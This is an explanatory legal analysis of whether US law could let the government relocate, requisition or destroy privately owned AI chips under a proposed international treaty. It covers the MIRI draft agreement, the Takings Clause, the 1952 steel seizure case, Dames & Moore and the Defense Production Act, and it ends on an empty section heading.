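# Legal authority to requisition and relocate privately owned AI chips

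## What a chip treaty would ask of domestic law

AI chips, also called AI accelerators, are processors built for the calculations that train and run AI models. They include the graphics processing units (GPUs) that fill data centers. Companies own most of them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owning company. Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips, and only a handful of firms can make them, so people who want governments to limit AI development tend to propose controls on the hardware. Some would have governments gather privately owned chips into monitored sites or destroy them.

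An international agreement to requisition or relocate AI chips would be a promise between states, but most of the chips belong to private owners. To keep the promise, each government would need power under its own law to order companies to ship their chips elsewhere, hand them over or let officials destroy them. Domestic law determines whether the United States, China and the European Union have that power, what they would owe the owners, and what new law they would need, and a treaty can leave all of these questions open. US courts apply some treaties, called self-executing treaties, directly as if they were statutes. Others need implementing legislation, a domestic statute that turns the promise into duties on private parties.

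### The terms of the draft agreement

The fullest proposal for moving chips comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit whose researchers expect that superhuman AI built with present methods would cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's Technical Governance Team (November 2025), contains fifteen draft articles with commentary. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) covers the same articles in a few pages. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans the largest AI training runs and monitors medium-sized ones. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not exist and call their numbers best guesses.

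Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that only the draft calls for consolidation, meaning the transfer of chips from many owners and places into fewer monitored facilities. Other plans rely on registration. For example, the Secure Chips Agreement in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) starts with unique chip identifiers and a registry, and later withholds the best chips from countries that stay out.

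The reason for moving chips is to give inspectors physical access to them. Scher and Thiergart (2024) pointed out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras at once, whereas chips that report their own location need better protection against tampering. The 2025 draft estimates that robust on-chip controls are two to five years away and treats in-person inspection as necessary until then.

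Article V of the draft sets out what each state must do about any "covered chip cluster", a set of AI chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, share fast network links or work together on a job, so three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building are enough. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI compares the threshold to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, so the rule could reach universities and start-ups as well as large cloud companies.

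Each state would have 120 days after the agreement takes effect to locate and inventory every covered cluster and consolidate the chips in facilities it has declared to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's administrative arm. By the same deadline, it would file a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. States could not split clusters to fall below the threshold. If the Technical Body found that the chips were still in too many places to monitor, it could require further consolidation.

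Any planned transfer of AI chips, even within one country, requires at least 14 days' notice and the Technical Body's approval. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the sister text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same 120-day and 14-day periods but requires only that inspectors have the chance to watch the transfer.

Article V also treats broken, defective and surplus chips as working chips until the Technical Body certifies their destruction. A state may not destroy them without international oversight, and nobody may salvage or resell their components without express permission. An owner who now sells old accelerators for parts would lose that income.

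How many chips would have to move depends largely on the size of the sites that hold them. Scher and colleagues would let sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents stay in place if the operator can fit them with the necessary security and monitoring. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 would have to move into larger facilities, where their owners could keep using them remotely. The appendix gives no explicit rule for sites between those sizes. Scher and colleagues add that some of the largest sites may eventually have to move away from population centers, though gradually. Their timetable sets a relocation date, day 100, only for clusters below 1,000. It also allows two years to register clusters of 16 to 100 chips, although Article V of the treaty text calls for consolidating them within 120 days. A legislature would have to choose between the two deadlines, and the choice would matter most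 to the smallest owners.

The number of small chip owners may grow. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that continued sales to many small buyers would make it much harder to consolidate chips later, and recommends that governments steer such buyers towards renting computing power over the internet instead.

### What the draft leaves to national law

In Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, Article V places almost every duty on "each Party", meaning the state, and none on companies. This wording suggests that states would need to pass implementing legislation. Officials would need authority to demand inventories from owners, let foreign inspectors into private buildings, order shipments, and forbid the splitting or resale of clusters. Article V has no equivalent to Article IX's express call for new statutes on penalties for prohibited AI research.

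The commentary mentions two American precedents for restricting private industry after a treaty: the 1998 statute that applied the Chemical Weapons Convention to US companies, and the amendments to the Clean Air Act that followed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances. Scher and colleagues give the constitutional question one sentence, writing that chip centralization in the United States "might run through the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause", under which the government can seize private property for public purposes if it pays.

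The Takings Clause presupposes that the government can take property and requires compensation, but it does not specify which official may act or under what statute. Relying on the clause also fits poorly with the paper's assurance that governments need not take ownership of any chips. If owners keep title and remote access, it is an open question whether there has been a taking at all.

No article in the draft entitles chip owners to compensation, but an appendix suggests that governments "may offer compensation" to owners who come forward early. Governments could buy chips outright, or let owners keep control of chips housed in a monitored facility, perhaps with subsidized electricity. They could also buy broken chips at a reduced price and destroy them. Members of the coalition's Executive Council, at first the United States and China, would fund the coalition's regular budget, but Scher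 and colleagues assign none of it to owners. The May 2026 summary does not mention payment.

Only states can raise disputes under Article XI of the agreement, so a chip owner with an objection would have to take it to its own country's courts.

The drafters don't deserve much blame for this. They say on the book's website that they are not policymakers and are "not well-versed in international law", and they expect governments to negotiate the real text with experts. Koopmanschap and Barten, who examine the enforceability of such agreements in more depth, leave legal frictions outside their scope. The existing work therefore covers in some detail how many chips a satellite can find, but has very little on the law for collecting them.

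### The example firm and three orders

The example firm is a hypothetical US cloud company with 100,000 accelerators. At an assumed $30,000 each, close to the price per chip implied by the draft's figure for 16 H100s, they are worth $3 billion. Three kinds of order could apply to the firm.

A relocation order would require the firm to move its chips to a monitored site, but the firm would keep title and some use of them. This is the ordinary case under Article V, and the burden depends on how widely the firm has spread its chips. If all 100,000 are on one campus, they could probably stay there, with inspectors and cameras. If they are spread over 200 sites with 500 chips each, the firm would have to move all of them. If its government gives notice on the day the agreement enters into force, the 14-day wait leaves 106 days for the move, and the firm would have to move more than 900 chips a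 day.

Relocation could leave the example firm paying rent on someone else's building while its own stands empty, because the firm earns its income by operating data centers. Scher and colleagues do not consider relocation overly onerous, since many customers already use distant computers through the cloud, and that is a fair point for a university laboratory. The firm may also lose some or all use of its chips. Under Article VII, the Technical Body can cap the speed of chips and the connections between them, and if it cannot verify what they are doing, they must be powered off. The firm would then hold title to $3 billion of idle machines. Even a restriction that lasts only until better on-chip controls arrive could wipe out most of their value, since Scher and colleagues put the life cycle of an AI chip at only a few years.

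A surrender order would transfer both title and possession to the government. The draft has no such rule for companies that comply, but two other provisions come close. The Executive Council could require a state that breaks the agreement to relinquish AI hardware. A state that withdraws would have 12 months to send its covered clusters abroad, to a place under council-approved control, or make them permanently inoperable. Either government would need a way to get the chips from their owners.

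Under a destruction order, the chips would be destroyed whether or not the firm handed them over first. The draft avoids this except for broken and surplus hardware and in the case of a withdrawing state. Destroying the existing stock would lengthen the time a rogue state needs to build dangerous AI, because the state would have to make new chips first, but the draft treats that gain as not clearly worth the loss of useful computing. Negotiators with less faith in inspections could decide otherwise.

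### Four questions for every order

Governments have taken, frozen and destroyed private property many times, including American steel mills, gold coins and a shipment of masks in the Chinese city of Dali. We can learn about chips from these cases only by asking the same questions about each one.

1. Who may give the order? It might be a president, a minister, an agency or a local official, and the power might come from a constitution, a statute or a licence that the owner once accepted.
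2. Must the government pay the owner, and how much?
3. What hearing or court review does the owner get, and does it come before or after the chips leave the building?
4. Where does the money come from?

An order may be lawful and still require the government to pay compensation, and an official with no authority to act does not gain it by offering a good price. Timing matters a great deal to the example firm. Its business is protected if a judge suspends the order, but damages awarded years later would only give it money, at a point when the chips would have been obsolete anyway. The source of the money is a separate question because a right to payment does not guarantee a budget for it, and in the United States, Congress controls spending. Dodge (2024), which discusses how Washington could acquire GPUs for a public cloud service, starts with the obvious route of Congress appropriating the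 funds. A treaty that makes several governments buy out their chip owners at once would need much larger appropriations. At $3 billion for 100,000 chips, a million chips would cost $30 billion.

### Requisition, regulation, forfeiture, freezing and vesting

Lawyers have different terms for the ways a state can take or control private property. The type of action determines who holds title afterwards and often whether anyone is compensated.

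| Term | What the government does | Who holds title afterwards | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requisition | Takes property or its use by compulsion, normally for payment | The government, or the owner if only the use passes | A navy takes over a merchant ship in wartime and pays the shipowner |
| Regulation | Limits what owners may do with their property | The owner | A city forbids a brickworks to fire its kilns near homes |
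| Forfeiture | Takes property because of its link to an offence | The government | Customs officers keep a boat that its owner used for smuggling |
| Freezing | Forbids dealings in the property | The owner | A bank may not pay out money from a sanctioned official's account |
| Vesting | Transfers title in foreign-owned property to itself | The government | A state at war takes over an enemy company's shares in a local factory |

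All five tools could apply to AI chips. A government might requisition the example firm's accelerators, regulate the training runs on them, or seize as forfeit any that a customer tried to smuggle abroad. Freezing, which US sanctions law calls "blocking", and vesting would matter for chips that a foreign company keeps in an American data center. As an American owner that has broken no law, the example firm would mostly face requisition and regulation, and a relocation order has features of both.

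### The Takings Clause

The main constitutional rule on payment in the United States is the last clause of the Fifth Amendment: "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation." Just compensation normally means the property's market value on the day the government takes it.

Courts distinguish physical takings from regulatory takings. In a physical taking, the government seizes or occupies property, for example by taking a truck or building a road across a field, and it must pay the owner whatever its purpose. In a regulatory taking, the owner keeps the property, but a rule restricts its use so severely that courts treat the rule as a taking. Judges usually decide whether a rule goes that far by weighing several factors, including how much value the owner lost and what the owner could reasonably have expected. Most regulations don't meet this standard, so the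 owner bears the loss.

Whether an order counts as a physical taking or as regulation could be worth billions to the example firm. A surrender order looks like a physical taking, and the law on payment for goods the government takes is comparatively firm. A destruction order is harder to classify, because the firm loses its chips while the government may gain nothing it can use. A relocation order is harder still. The firm keeps title, which suggests regulation, but officials decide where the chips are and who may touch them, which begins to look like possession.

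Existing technology cases give little guidance on whether the government must pay for a ban or a forced sale. *TakeTok*, an article in the University of Chicago Legal Forum, says this is because companies have challenged US export bans on software and technology under the Constitution's free-speech and due-process clauses.

According to Lawfare, Elon Musk's company xAI has already used the Takings Clause against a much lighter measure, arguing that a California disclosure law took its trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026 a federal court refused to suspend the law because xAI had not shown that the high-level disclosures threatened any secrets. The example firm would have no such difficulty showing harm if the government removed its accelerators. In June 2026 the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy also invoked the clause against Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants the public to reclaim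 wealth that AI companies built on the public's creative work.

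## The 1952 steel mill seizure and presidential power without a statute

The Takings Clause does not settle whether a president may order a taking without Congress. The leading American case on that question is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court held, 6–3, that President Harry Truman had no power to seize the country's steel mills. No statute authorized the seizure, and a president who wanted to collect AI chips before Congress had acted would be in much the same position.

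### The seizure and the suit

Late in 1951, during the Korean War, the steel companies and their workers could not agree on new contracts. The United Steelworkers union gave notice that it would strike when the old contracts ran out on December 31. Truman referred the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, the federal agency in charge of wartime pay controls, and the union postponed its strike while the Board worked. The union accepted the settlement the Board recommended, but the companies rejected it. The union set a new strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9, 1952.

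A few hours before that deadline, Truman signed Executive Order 10340, which directed Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the company presidents to stay on as managers for the United States. The order let the companies continue collecting revenue and paying dividends, and Sawyer was to return each mill once he judged that government possession was no longer necessary. He could also set the terms of employment, which the two sides had been fighting over. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and wrote again twelve days later, but Congress took no action.

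The companies obeyed under protest and sued. According to Milestone Documents' *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the government's lawyer told the district court that the seizure rested on the president's inherent executive power, not on any statute. Judge Pine rejected that claim and on April 30 ordered Sawyer to stop. The court of appeals suspended the order the same day, so the mills stayed under government control until the Supreme Court ruled on June 2, 55 days after the seizure.

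The government had also argued that judges should not step in at such an early stage, because the companies could later seek money in the Court of Claims, which heard such suits against the United States. Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, answered that damage to a running business is hard to measure and that earlier cases cast doubt on whether owners could recover anything for an *unlawful* seizure. Justice William O. Douglas explained in a footnote that the government is liable for a taking only if Congress, or an official whom Congress empowered, authorized it. An owner who lets an unauthorized seizure go ahead and sues for compensation afterwards may therefore recover nothing.

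### The routes Truman passed over

One of Truman's lawful options was the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which let a president appoint a board of inquiry and then ask a court to delay a strike for up to 80 days. If that did not end the dispute, the president had to report to Congress with recommendations. Congress had passed the act over Truman's veto, and the American Institute in Taiwan's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v Sawyer (1952)* attributes his refusal to use it to his opposition. In court, the government made the better argument that the Wage Stabilization Board had already delayed the strike for 99 days, longer than Taft-Hartley could have.

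The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) let the president condemn real property, which required going to court and paying the owner. The government called that procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. The DPA's requisition title has since lapsed.

The Selective Service Act of 1948 offered a faster route. The president could place a compulsory order for defense goods and take over any plant that failed to fill it. Justice Tom Clark noted that the government never explained why it had not used the act. He doubted that lack of time was the reason, because in September 1918 the War Department had served a compulsory order on a Pennsylvania enameling company and seized its plant on the same day.

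Truman could also have asked Congress for a special statute. He told Congress that it was free to reject the seizure, but he did not ask for its approval first.

### Black's ground and Jackson's categories

Black reasoned that a president's power to issue such an order must come from a statute or from the Constitution, and the government did not rely on a statute. The president's role as commander in chief did not authorize the order, because keeping factories open during a labor dispute is a job for lawmakers. Nor did his duty to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed", because Congress makes the laws that he executes. Like a statute, the order set out a policy, gave reasons for it and authorized an official to issue further rules. Black had no doubt that Congress could have taken the mills.

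Four Justices joined Justice Black's opinion and Clark agreed only with the result, but all five wrote separately. Fisher, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube CO. v. Sawyer 343 U.S. 579 (1952)*, finds that only Black and Douglas insisted on specific constitutional or statutory authority for a seizure. Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence has been the most influential, and the Robert H. Jackson Center's *The Three-Part Framework, Jackson's Youngstown Opinion* calls it the gold standard for analyzing executive power. Jackson thought that a president's power rises and falls with the position Congress has taken, and he described three situations.

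**When Congress has authorized the act,** the president has his own powers plus everything Congress can delegate, and a challenger carries a heavy burden. Jackson's example was *Curtiss-Wright* (1936), in which the Court upheld an arms embargo that Franklin Roosevelt imposed under a resolution of Congress.

**Congress has neither granted nor denied the power.** Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the outcome depends more on events than on legal theory. During the Civil War, Abraham Lincoln suspended habeas corpus, the right to have a judge review one's detention, although the Constitution does not say who may do so. Congress ratified his action in 1863.

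When the president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress, his power is "at its lowest ebb". He can win only if the Constitution gives him authority over the matter and puts it beyond the reach of Congress. Jackson's example was Roosevelt's attempt to remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which the Court held unlawful in 1935 in a decision that later rulings have narrowed.

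Jackson put the steel seizure in the category where presidential power is weakest. Congress had provided for compulsory orders, condemnation and the Taft-Hartley procedure, and Truman had used none of them. In 1947 Congress had voted down an amendment that would have let presidents seize plants in emergencies. Justice Felix Frankfurter treated that vote as if Congress had written a ban on such seizures into the Taft-Hartley Act.

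### The case for Truman

Chief Justice Fred Vinson wrote for the three dissenters, and his argument is stronger than the 6–3 result suggests. American forces had suffered more than 108,000 casualties in Korea. According to uncontradicted sworn statements, 84% of the output of certain alloy steels went into military equipment, and there was no large stockpile. Congress had ordered the rearmament program and the price controls. A strike would have wrecked the rearmament program, and the price rise that the companies wanted would have damaged the price controls. Vinson argued that Truman seized the mills to keep both programs running until Congress could decide, and that Truman had promised to accept its decision. The companies would receive just compensation in the meantime.

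Some history also supported Vinson's position. Lincoln took over railways and telegraph lines before Congress authorized it. In June 1941, six months before the United States entered the Second World War, Roosevelt seized a strike-bound aircraft plant in California, and Robert Jackson, then attorney general, defended the seizure.

Jackson replied that he would not be bound by his own earlier advocacy. He also distinguished the earlier seizure, in which the aircraft company had binding government contracts, the plant held government property, and the owners had all but consented. Frankfurter found only three comparable precedents, all between June and December 1941. Douglas answered the promise of compensation most directly, reasoning that only Congress can raise the money, so only Congress can authorize the seizure or ratify it afterwards.

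None of this fully answers Vinson's point about time. Frankfurter expressly left open whether a president could order a short seizure that would end automatically unless Congress approved it. Justice Harold Burton did not decide what a president could do in the face of an imminent invasion or threatened attack, and Clark thought that when Congress has not set a procedure, a president's power depends on how serious the emergency is.

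### Iran, and the limits of *Dames & Moore*

In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a president's interference with private rights to carry out an agreement that the Senate never approved. After Iranian militants took American diplomats hostage in November 1979, President Jimmy Carter froze Iranian government assets in the United States. Dames & Moore, an engineering firm, sued Iran for about $3.4 million in unpaid fees and obtained court orders attaching Iranian assets, which reserved them to pay any judgment. In January 1981 the United States agreed to end such lawsuits and send the claims to an international tribunal, and Iran released the hostages. Carter and his successor, Ronald Reagan, issued executive orders that cancelled the attachments, required the transfer of the assets and suspended the claims.

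Justice William Rehnquist, who had been Jackson's law clerk when the Court decided the steel case, wrote the opinion. He held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), the basis of most US sanctions, authorized the first two steps. No statute authorized the suspension of claims, but the Court upheld it because presidents had settled Americans' claims against foreign governments since the eighteenth century, and Congress had long known of the practice and passed laws to accommodate it. In 1949, for example, Congress set up a procedure for distributing the proceeds of such settlements.

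A government lawyer defending a chip order would certainly cite Dames & Moore v. Regan, but the case supports much less than a power to take goods. The firm could no longer sue Iran in American courts and instead had to take its claims to a tribunal, which had a fund of Iranian money to pay awards. The president took no goods from the firm. Its attachments of Iranian assets had always depended on a government licence that officials could revoke, so the Court held that cancelling them was not a taking. It left open whether suspending the claims might be one. Rehnquist stressed that the decision was narrow and did not give presidents a general power to settle claims, even against foreign governments. Presidents have long settled such claims by agreement with other states, but they have no comparable tradition of collecting computers from American companies to carry out an agreement.

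### Wartime takings that rested on statutes

Presidents have taken a great deal of private property in wartime, usually with authority from Congress. Frankfurter found that, at least 16 times since 1916, Congress had authorized the government to seize production, transport, communications or storage facilities. Each time, Congress had attached limits, such as an expiry date, a defined emergency or a requirement to negotiate with the owner first.

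The act of October 16, 1941 applied the same approach to movable goods. It let the president requisition military equipment, and the machinery and materials needed to make or operate it, if the need was immediate and he had exhausted every other way of getting the property on fair terms. The government had to pay fair and just compensation, and an owner who thought the offer too low could take half of it and sue for more. The statute therefore settled most of the questions that Truman's order left open to dispute, namely who could take property, under what conditions, for how long and with what remedy for the owner.

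The Second War Powers Act of March 1942 went further by letting the government take immediate possession of land needed for the war, along with personal property located on the land or used with it, as soon as it had filed condemnation proceedings. A statute with similar wording today could reach a data center and the accelerators inside it. The act also gave the president broad power to allocate scarce materials.

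In 1941, even Roosevelt, who claimed broad powers for the presidency, asked Congress for authority before taking foreign merchant ships stranded in American harbors. Congress soon granted it.

### Three chip orders without a statute

A president might cite only an emergency and order the example firm to move its 100,000 accelerators to a monitored site. The firm would keep title, but the steel seizure was unlawful even though the companies kept title, their managers and their dividends. Calling the order a regulation would not help much, since Black objected to presidential lawmaking in general. The government would argue that Congress has never addressed the consolidation of chips, which puts the order in Jackson's zone of twilight. The firm would reply that Congress has set up procedures for acquiring property for national defense and let the DPA's requisition power expire. The firm has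 the stronger argument, particularly if the government spent months negotiating a treaty and could have gone to Congress during those months.

A president would have the strongest legal case when responding to a sudden danger, such as a banned training run already under way, with an order to switch off the chips for a few weeks unless Congress extended it. Even then, the government's argument would depend on questions that the Justices left open. The case for destroying the chips would be weaker because destruction is permanent.

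Without Senate approval, the president's signature on a chip treaty would give him no new law to execute, because the Constitution requires the consent of two thirds of the senators present. Whether a ratified treaty would supply the missing authority is a separate question, which arose with the Chemical Weapons Convention. The government could point out that courts give presidents more room in foreign affairs, as Jackson accepted. But the order would apply to an American company's property inside the United States. Jackson was alarmed that a president might expand his power over the country's internal affairs by sending troops abroad. The same objection applies to a president who gains power over domestic data centers by signing an international agreement.

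An order forcing the transfer of privately owned chips would be weakest if a statute forbade it. The president could then win only by showing that Congress had no power over the matter, and Congress plainly has power over commerce and the taking of property. A failed bill to authorize chip requisitions could also hurt the president's case. A firm challenging the order would cite Frankfurter's treatment of the rejected 1947 amendment, although many judges today give rejected proposals less weight than he did. An administration unsure of its votes may therefore do better to wait until it has them before asking Congress for the power.

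In all three situations, the example firm could ask for an injunction before the chips left the building. Judge Pine issued his injunction 22 days after the steel seizure, well within the 120 days that the MIRI draft allows for consolidation. But steel mills stay where they are during a lawsuit, while a government could move or dismantle many of the chips in three weeks, so the firm would need to sue at once.

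Governments can avoid this dispute if the owner agrees. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* contrasts Truman's seizure with the Trump administration's 2025 stakes in companies such as the chipmaker Intel, which gave the government 9.9% of its shares. Some companies may have consented under pressure, but a company that has formally consented is unlikely to sue. An administration could similarly offer a cloud company federal contracts or faster permits if it moves its chips voluntarily. The article predicts an eventual lawsuit if the government makes such conditions routine.

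## The Defense Production Act and chips already installed

The steel companies' case established that a president needs a statute to take private property, so an administration that wanted to collect AI chips quickly would look for an existing one. The most likely candidate is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in September 1950 to equip the country for the Korean War. Presidents have since used it for purposes ranging from missile production to deliveries of baby formula, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. The DPA gives a president strong power over goods and services that a company sells, but much less over machines that the company has already installed and plans to keep.

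### The requisition power that ended in 1953

The Defense Production Act of 1950 originally covered both situations. Title II let the president requisition equipment and supplies for national defense and required him to pay the owner just compensation. In July 1951 Congress added a power to condemn property. Under Title II, a president who could show a defense need for the example firm's 100,000 accelerators could have taken them and paid about $3 billion.

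Congress let Title II end at the close of June 30, 1953, and repealed what remained of it in 2009. A lawyer for the example firm would rely on this history. The opening words of the 1950 Act describe a system of "priorities and allocations for materials and facilities" and, separately, a power to "authorize the requisitioning thereof". Congress evidently thought that allocating goods differed from requisitioning them, and it kept only the allocation power. The government could answer that this power is as broadly worded as ever, and that ending one power doesn't shrink another. That is a fair reply for orders that restrict how owners use their chips, but a poor one for an order to surrender them, which would do exactly what Title II once allowed.

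### Priority orders and computing time

The main surviving power is section 101(a). It lets the president require companies to put contracts he considers necessary or appropriate for national defense ahead of all others, and require any company he finds capable of the work to accept such contracts. He may also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for the same purpose.

An order under the first part, called a rated order, could easily reach the example firm's computing time. The firm rents out its accelerators every day, and the Act's definition of "services" includes any effort needed for the use of a "critical technology item". In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), law professor Alan Rozenshtein calls this kind of priority over other customers well established and notes that the government regularly uses it to buy software and IT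 services. The government would pay for the time, and Section 707 bars the firm from charging more than it does for comparable orders. The section also protects the firm from damages if the order keeps it from serving other customers.

Reserving capacity would probably be lawful too, since cloud companies already sell reserved capacity to large customers. An administration might reserve the whole fleet and leave it idle. At an illustrative price of $2 per accelerator per hour, 100,000 accelerators would cost about $1.75 billion a year, so in under two years the government would spend more than the chips are worth. It would also have to explain how leaving them idle promotes the national defense.

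A rated order for the chips themselves is harder to defend. Commerce Department rules let a company reject a rated order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", unless the department directs otherwise. The example firm supplies computing time and has never sold accelerators. If Commerce did direct otherwise, the question would be whether the Act can make a company supply something outside its normal business. Rozenshtein reports that the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security think it can. He sides more with James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, who argues that Congress should have stated such a power clearly if it wanted one. Baker was writing about products that a company doesn't ordinarily make. An order for the example firm's accelerators would go further, because it would require the firm to sell the equipment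 it uses to provide its service.

The firm also does not offer to move its own equipment to someone else's building as a service. But the president could use rated orders on the other companies involved. The Act's definition of "services" includes moving property by all modes of civil transportation, so he could require a trucking company to give the shipment priority. He could also require the operator of a monitored data center to make room for the chips, because that operator sells space. These orders would solve the practical problems of relocating the chips, but they would not give him the authority to order the relocation.

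### What "allocate" covers

The allocation power is the government's most promising way to reach the chips directly. The Act defines "materials" to include "commodities, articles, components" and "products", which is broad enough to cover an accelerator. "Facilities" include nearly all buildings and structures other than farms, churches and private homes, and services relating to their use, so they cover a data center. The president may allocate all of these "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he considers necessary or appropriate.

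On the broad reading, the President could allocate the example firm's accelerators to approved uses on the condition that they run only at a monitored site. Congress's findings at the start of the Act support this reading because they mention the "diversion of certain materials and facilities from ordinary use to national defense purposes". Commerce's allocation rules, in Part 700 of its regulations, also provide for several kinds of order. A set-aside requires a company to reserve capacity for rated orders it has yet to receive. A directive can forbid the use of particular materials or facilities, or divert them to another purpose. The government could rely on that language to order the firm to switch off its largest training clusters, though it would still have to show a defense purpose.

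On the narrow reading, to allocate is to divide a limited supply among people who want it, as the government did during the Korean War when it split aluminum, copper and other materials between military and civilian production. Installed chips have already reached their user. The firm would add that section 101(a) does not mention equipment, whereas section 101(c), a separate power over energy supplies, covers "materials, equipment, and services". The Act also limits "facilities" to buildings, structures and other improvements to real property, which hardly describes a server that a technician can unplug and remove. Under Commerce's rules, officials may use the allocation power only when priority orders can't meet a defense shortage or would badly disrupt normal supply, and a treaty that limits AI does not create a shortage of chips for the military.

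Judges have had little chance to choose between the two readings because presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, as Baker has documented. Rozenshtein thinks the power's breadth arguably favors the government in a dispute over the terms on which a company sells an existing service. He also expects courts to apply the major questions doctrine, under which they look for clear authorization from Congress before accepting a claim of vast power. That doctrine figured in the Supreme Court's 2026 decision against emergency tariffs. An order limiting how the firm uses its chips therefore has a reasonable chance of surviving, while a relocation order is doubtful. A surrender order would probably fail, and so would a destruction order, since destroying a chip does not allocate it to anybody.

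The nearest precedent for a compulsory handover comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. In spring 2020, federal agents found an alleged hoarder holding about 192,000 N95 respirator masks. The Department of Health and Human Services used the DPA to order him to hand them over to the government and promised to pay their pre-pandemic market value. So the Act can apply to goods already in a private warehouse. But the case differs from requisitioning a cloud company's working accelerators, because the masks were stock for resale, hospitals needed them within days, and the owner was in no position to fight a test case.

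Section 101(b) would also restrict a nationwide program. The president may not use these powers to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he finds, first, that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and second, that defense needs for it cannot otherwise be met without dislocating the civilian market enough to cause "appreciable hardship". An order to one firm would probably not count as control of general distribution, but a program on the scale of MIRI's draft treaty would come close. Chips might well be scarce and critical. The second finding would be awkward because it presumes that the armed forces need the chips, and the purpose of the treaty is to stop people from using them.

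When the president allocates a material, section 701(e) requires him to give small businesses a fair share of it, where practicable, in proportion to what they normally receive. A plan that took all the chips from start-ups but left the largest data centers in place would be hard to reconcile with that duty, unless the start-ups kept remote access to the chips.

The Act also applies only in the United States and its territories, so an order under it would not cover accelerators that the example firm keeps in Ireland or Japan.

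### Hoarding, penalties and inspections

Section 102 forbids anyone to accumulate materials that the president has designated as scarce, beyond the reasonable demands of business or home consumption or for resale above prevailing market prices. The president would first have to publish a notice in the Federal Register designating AI chips as scarce. Even then, 100,000 accelerators rented to customers are within the reasonable demands of a cloud business. The section might apply to a speculator who stockpiles unopened chips. It does not require anyone to sell or reserve computing time, and it does not authorize officials to collect or move the excess chips.

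Under section 103, anyone who willfully disobeys a Title I order faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a firm with $3 billion of chips, although the prison term might deter its executives. Section 706 is more useful, since it lets the government ask a federal court for an injunction without posting a bond. A firm that ignored the injunction would be in contempt of court.

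The example firm would have no right to a hearing before an order took effect. Rozenshtein expects a company in that position to comply under protest and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days. That works well for a dispute over computing time, but if the firm complied with a relocation order, its chips might be moved before a judge ruled.

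The Act is most useful to a chip treaty at the inventory stage. Section 705 lets the president demand reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony as needed to enforce or administer the Act, including for studies of American industry. Joe Biden used it in a 2023 executive order, since rescinded, that required companies to report on their AI training and on the location and power of very large computing clusters. The register of chips in Article V of the draft would require similar information about far more owners.

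Section 705 makes it a crime to disclose confidential information that a company has supplied, unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the interest of national defense. He would have to make that determination before officials could send the register of the firm's serial numbers abroad to the Coalition Technical Body.

Payment is the weak point of the scheme. A rated order is a purchase, so the buyer pays, but Title I has no rule for compensating an owner whose property the president allocates. The firm would have to sue under the Takings Clause. Section 711 authorizes $133 million a year to carry out the Act, less than a twentieth of what the example firm's chips are worth. Congress can provide far more, and has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for DPA activities since fiscal year 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization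 Act of 2026* (2026). Most of that money went to the pandemic response, and much of the rest to expanding production.

### Whether an arms-limiting treaty promotes "national defense"

All these orders must promote national defense, which the Act defines as "programs for military and energy production or construction", military or infrastructure aid to foreign nations, homeland security, stockpiling, space, and directly related activities. The definition also includes emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on the country.

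The government would rely on the last of these. If officials believe that an uncontrolled AI system could disable power grids or hospitals, they can argue that guarding the chips that might run it protects critical infrastructure. The president decides what is "necessary or appropriate", and judges are reluctant to second-guess him on defense. Presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of "national defense" for decades. Grabow (2026) complains in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, of an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" that lets administrations subsidize the industries they favor.

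But a president who subsidizes a factory still adds to the country's productive capacity. Nearly everything in the Act's definition of national defense is something the government wants more of, and the Act's stated purpose is an industrial base that can supply the armed forces and respond to disasters. A treaty to hold back AI would reduce that industry's output. The definition's inclusion of homeland security doesn't help the government's case either, because the Act ties that term to terrorist attacks.

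Consolidating chips conflicts more directly with section 2(b)(6), which directs the government to encourage the "geographic dispersal of industrial facilities" so that an enemy cannot destroy them by attacking a few small areas. The provision is only a statement of policy and wouldn't by itself defeat an order, but the example firm could cite it prominently in its complaint. A president could avoid much of this difficulty if Congress declared, in the statute implementing the treaty, that carrying out the treaty counts as national defense. Without such a declaration, the firm has a serious argument that the Act does not apply at all.

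### The Act in 2026

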